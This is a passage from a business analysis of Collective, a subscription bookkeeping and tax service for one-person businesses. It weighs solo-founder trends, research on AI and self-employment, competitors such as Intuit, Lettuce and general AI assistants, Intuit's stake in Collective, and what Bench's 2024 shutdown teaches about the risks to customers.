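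Many solo founders later hire employees. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025), based on companies that use Carta's software to track who owns their shares, found that solo founders started 36.3% of new startups in the first half of 2025, up from 23.7% in 2019. But they hired their first employee sooner than teams of founders did. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) describes Maor Shlomo, who had run a company of more than 100 people and then built Base44, a tool for making software by chatting with an AI, on his own in four months. Base44 had eight employees by the time the website company Wix bought it in 2025. Because Collective serves one-person businesses, Shlomo would have outgrown it within months.

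Stripe's own growth could also explain part of the increase. Stripe processed $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025, 34% more than the year before, and more new companies joined than in any earlier year. Two years of 34% growth would raise the total by 80%. If solo businesses moved to Stripe from other payment companies at that pace, the number above $1 million on Stripe could nearly double even if the number nationwide stayed the same. Collective operates only in the United States, but 57% of the companies that joined Stripe in 2025 were in other countries.

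It's hard to tell from government figures how much of the increase is real. Until 2022, the Census Bureau assumed that a business with receipts above certain limits must have employees, and left it out of the nonemployer count. Tedeschi and colleagues explain that the bureau raised those limits that year, and the number of high-earning nonemployers jumped. Part of the increase from 2021 to 2022 therefore comes from the new rule, and the bureau advises against treating its yearly figures as a continuous series. Stripe's comparison starts in 2023, so it avoids this particular problem.

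There is better evidence that new businesses grow faster than they used to. Tedeschi and colleagues found that the share of businesses reaching $1 million in total revenue within a year of joining Stripe was about 30% higher for those that joined in 2025 than for those that joined in 2023. Having more customers wouldn't by itself raise Stripe's share, but attracting more promising companies could. The figure also covers businesses of every kind, including those with staff.

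The number of solopreneurs earning over $100,000 a year has risen by a third since 2022, according to Carey. That is much slower than the growth in the number earning over $1 million, but it is more relevant to Collective because many more people earn over $100,000, and Collective's main plan begins to make sense at that income.

Most new solo founders earn far less than that. Among those who set up companies through Atlas, median revenue in the first six months fell 23% in 2025, while revenue at the 90th percentile rose 19%. Founders in the top tenth made 61 times as much as the median founder, up from 34 times four years earlier. AI has probably made it easier both to build a successful business alone and to start one that earns almost nothing. Collective can profit from the successful founders, but those who earn little add to the number of people who see its advertisements and have no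 use for the S Corp plan.

Even a successful founder may be a poor fit for Collective. After two years, Carey's top founders sold to customers in an average of 40 countries outside the United States. Such businesses often have to handle sales taxes in many places, which Collective's membership doesn't cover. Atlas founders also often form C corporations, which pay their own income tax and are the usual choice for companies that want venture capital. A company can't be a C corporation and an S corporation at the same time, and it generally can't get S corporation status once a venture fund owns shares.

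A business with high revenue can also have thin profit. The Asia Business Daily describes a founder named Broca who runs an AI tools company alone, has more than 10,000 paying customers and expects $10 million in revenue this year. He lost money on some accounts because he paid Anthropic for every customer request that its Claude model handled, and he eventually switched to a free Chinese model. The S corporation saving depends on profit, so he could save less on $10 million in sales than a consultant does on $300,000 in fees.

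### Research on AI and new businesses

Independent research gives Collective's bet some support, mostly among consultants and other professionals. Liya Palagashvili is a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. In *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that business applications showing no sign of plans to hire rose by 26.8% between early 2024 and early 2026 in four sectors where AI can do much of the work: professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance. In construction and wholesale trade, they fell by 0.4%. Applications in the two groups of sectors had followed similar trends until the end of 2023.

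Many business applications never lead to any income, so Palagashvili also looked at a household survey. In the ten occupations most exposed to AI, the number of self-employed people without staff rose by 20% between 2022–2023 and 2025, while it barely changed in the ten least exposed. Among management analysts, the occupation closest to consulting, the share working alone rose from 5.6% to 7.0%. Consultants are typical Collective customers, so this is probably the best independent sign that its market is growing.

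She warned that the pattern doesn't prove AI caused the change. AI may have let people do research, drafting, design and other work that used to require colleagues, but they may also have gone freelance because they couldn't find jobs. Rembrand Koning, a Harvard Business School professor who studied 50,000 startups, found that AI-centred ones had 25% fewer employees on average, according to The Asia Business Daily. He also named hiring freezes and longer job searches as reasons for the rise in startups.

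Why people work for themselves matters to Collective because it affects how long they stay customers. A consultant who left a job because she could earn more alone will probably need a bookkeeper for years, but one who freelances while looking for a job may close her business as soon as she is hired, perhaps before her fees have covered what Collective spent to sign her up.

In an interview published by Interactive Brokers, the economist Michael Normyle called AI a key contributor to the growth in business applications but not the only one. The pandemic clearly mattered too, since the number of nonemployers grew by 4.9% in 2021 and 4.7% in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and by only about 2% in 2023. Tedeschi and colleagues argue that fraud may have explained an earlier rise, when the government offered pandemic loans, but doesn't explain the latest one because no similar programme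 exists now. They also note that new business registrations have risen since 2017 by about 40% in Australia and 80% in France.

It is a little less certain that new businesses are avoiding hiring. Tedeschi and colleagues found that applications from businesses likely to hire had stayed roughly flat for 18 months while total applications surged. However, the Bank of America Institute found that such applications were 15.1% higher in January 2026 than a year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A single month can be unusual, and Palagashvili found that they fell 6.4% over two years in the sectors most exposed to AI. If AI helps people start businesses but they still hire as they grow, Collective will gain more customers but lose the best ones sooner.

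### What else an owner could buy

The designer has several other ways to get her books and taxes done. They differ more in who does the work and who knows her business than in which forms they can produce.

A local accountant is the closest substitute for the S Corp plan. The accountant probably charges more, but the owner gets one person who knows her affairs, gives advice and, if qualified, represents her before the IRS in an audit, which Collective won't do. An accountant who knows that the designer stores family furniture in a rented unit is also more likely to question the charge than one who reviews hundreds of similar accounts. But many accountants either don't do monthly bookkeeping for very small clients or charge extra for it, and they too are hard to reach in March.

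Intuit sells the main do-it-yourself alternative. At 2025 list prices, its simplest full version of QuickBooks plus basic payroll for one employee cost roughly $1,100 a year, and TurboTax software for the business return cost about $200 more. The designer would save about $2,900 a year by using these instead of Collective. If the work took her five hours a month, she would be paying Collective about $48 for each hour saved, or more, because Collective would still leave her some of the tasks. That is a good price for someone who bills clients $100 an hour and has enough work to fill the time, but not for someone with free afternoons.

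QuickBooks customers can also pay Intuit for a bookkeeper, and TurboTax customers can have a tax expert prepare an S corporation return. An owner can therefore buy from Intuit most of what Collective offers, though she has to choose the pieces and make sure that the payroll, books and return agree. Intuit sells a cheaper version of QuickBooks for solo owners, at about $20 a month in 2025, designed for people who report business profit on their personal returns. It therefore competes with Collective's LLC plan, which costs ten times as much and includes bookkeeping and a basic return.

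Lettuce, a younger company, is much more like Collective. It also sells solo owners a subscription that covers the S corporation election, payroll, bookkeeping and tax returns. Lettuce builds its system around a business bank account, so it can set aside tax money when a client pays and send the quarterly payments itself. Unless Collective's planned banking products do the same, an owner who mainly wants to stop thinking about quarterly taxes has good reason to prefer Lettuce.

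LegalZoom reaches many owners before any of these companies do, because people use it to register a business. In 2025 its basic LLC package was free apart from the state's fee, and it made its money on services customers added later, such as legal advice and help with annual filings. An owner who only wants an LLC doesn't need a $199 monthly plan. LegalZoom can sell her tax and bookkeeping help once she earns more, while Collective has to pay for advertising to reach her.

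General AI assistants are the cheapest option, at about $20 a month in 2025 for an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude subscription. An assistant can sort an exported list of transactions, explain what a reasonable salary means and check a draft return for mistakes. The newest models can also calculate simple personal returns very accurately when they write and test a program for the job. But the owner still has to run payroll through a service, send the payments and file on time, and nobody reimburses the penalty if the assistant makes a mistake. An assistant can therefore be much more useful to someone who would have done her own taxes anyway than to someone who pays Collective to keep track of deadlines.

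### Intuit as investor and rival

Intuit now owns shares in Collective, a competitor, so it profits if Collective succeeds. Neither company has said how much Intuit invested or whether it has a say in Collective's decisions.

Large companies often make such investments as insurance. If solo owners turn out to want a complete service instead of software, Intuit owns part of a company that sells one. It may also learn what customers will pay and which tasks AI handles well, depending on how much information its shares entitle it to. Collective gets money and a well-known backer.

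Intuit has a small stake in Collective, which competes for clients with the many local accountants who use QuickBooks and Intuit's professional tax software. Because Collective has its own ledger, Intuit may lose a QuickBooks subscription each time an owner leaves an accountant for Collective. Its stake is unlikely to make up for many such losses, so Intuit has a strong reason to keep improving its own service for solo owners.

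Intuit could eventually buy Collective, which would let the other investors sell their shares, but competition authorities might object. When Intuit bought the personal finance company Credit Karma in 2020, the Justice Department required Credit Karma to sell its tax-filing business first. Intuit's stake could also discourage a competitor from buying Collective if it doesn't want Intuit to see Collective's figures.

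### Who gains from cheaper AI

Radfar compares Collective with traditional accounting firms when arguing that it "scales with intelligence," and it probably does have an advantage over them. It sells a fixed service to similar customers and controls its software, so it can use better AI to lower its costs fairly quickly. A small practice has to buy suitable software and change its working methods. But some are doing so, and they can use the time they save to lower their prices or give better advice.

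Cheaper AI probably helps Collective much less against Intuit. Both can use the leading models, but Intuit has far more transactions to train its software on. It can also offer new features to its millions of existing customers without paying to acquire them. PYMNTS noted in its article on Collective that established providers of financial software retain advantages, even as AI helps solo founders build larger businesses.

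Collective's narrow focus gives it a different advantage. QuickBooks has to work for restaurants, builders and companies with 50 employees, while Collective can design everything for one owner with one salary. Because Collective handles the books, payroll and business return together, its software can check them against each other, which could reduce mistakes as well as costs. But Lettuce and Formations, its most similar rivals, have the same focus, and more are likely to appear. Stanciuc called the field of AI finance tools crowded and noted that another company in it, Hyphenate, raised $45 million in the same week as Collective.

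When every competitor's costs fall, customers usually get much of the benefit. Suppose AI cuts Collective's bookkeeping cost from $1,600 to $400 per member a year. If Collective keeps its price the same, it makes $1,200 more per member. But if Lettuce saves the same amount and lowers its price by $1,200, Collective may have to do the same, which would return its profit per member to about what it was before. Collective's price for S corporation owners has gone up, which suggests that competition hasn't yet forced it to share its savings.

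The LLC plan is more exposed than the S Corp plan to competition from cheap software and general AI assistants. It consists mainly of bookkeeping, tax estimates and a simple return, which are the tasks those tools do best. The S Corp plan also includes payroll, a harder tax return and an account manager, and an owner who makes a mistake in the payroll or the return can face a penalty. Better AI could therefore make the S Corp plan more profitable for Collective and give owners less reason to buy the LLC plan.

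### What happened to Bench

Bench, a bookkeeping company founded in Vancouver in 2012, failed in a way that hurt its customers. It kept the books of small American businesses for a monthly fee, using software to import transactions and bookkeepers to sort them. It had raised $113 million from investors including Bain Capital Ventures and Shopify, close to the roughly $122 million that Collective's investors have put in. It advertised that it had more than 35,000 customers in the United States.

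On 27 December 2024, four days before the end of the tax year, Bench shut down without warning and customers lost access to their books. The company said they would be able to download their records until early March and suggested they ask the IRS for six more months to file. An extension doesn't give owners more time to pay, so they still had to estimate what they owed, and Bench had the books they needed to do it. Customers who had paid in advance also didn't know whether anyone would do the work or return their money.

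Bench shut down after its bank called in its loan. Ian Crosby, a co-founder whom the board had replaced as chief executive in 2021, blamed his successors' strategy. Three days after the shutdown, Employer.com, a San Francisco company that sells payroll and staffing services, announced that it would buy Bench and keep the service going, so most customers lost access only briefly. Some complained that they could get their records only by agreeing to be transferred to the new owner.

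Like Bench, Collective charges a monthly fee, combines software with staff, and relies on investors' money. Bench kept customers' books in its own software, so they couldn't simply log in to QuickBooks and carry on. Collective once used QuickBooks and Xero, but with Open Ledger it can now keep every customer's books in its own system too. Doing so may improve the service, though it would make a sudden closure harder on customers unless they can easily export their records.

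The comparison with Bench is weaker on costs and debt. Bench did much of its work before language models could sort transactions well, and its customers were more varied than one-person businesses. Collective charges for payroll and tax work as well as bookkeeping, and much of what its customers pay for depends on a tax saving they can measure. Bench's bank could demand repayment at the worst moment, while General Catalyst says its fund collects only from customers' fees. If the fund withdrew, Collective would grow more slowly but wouldn't have to close for that reason alone.

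If Collective closed in late December, its S Corp members would have more to sort out than most of Bench's customers did. The designer's last quarterly tax payment is due in mid-January, the wage statement for her own salary at the end of January, and the business return in mid-March. Gusto runs the payroll under the 2024 terms, so her payroll records would probably survive. She could protect most of the rest by regularly downloading her monthly reports, transaction list and filed returns. This takes a few minutes a month and would let another accountant take over.
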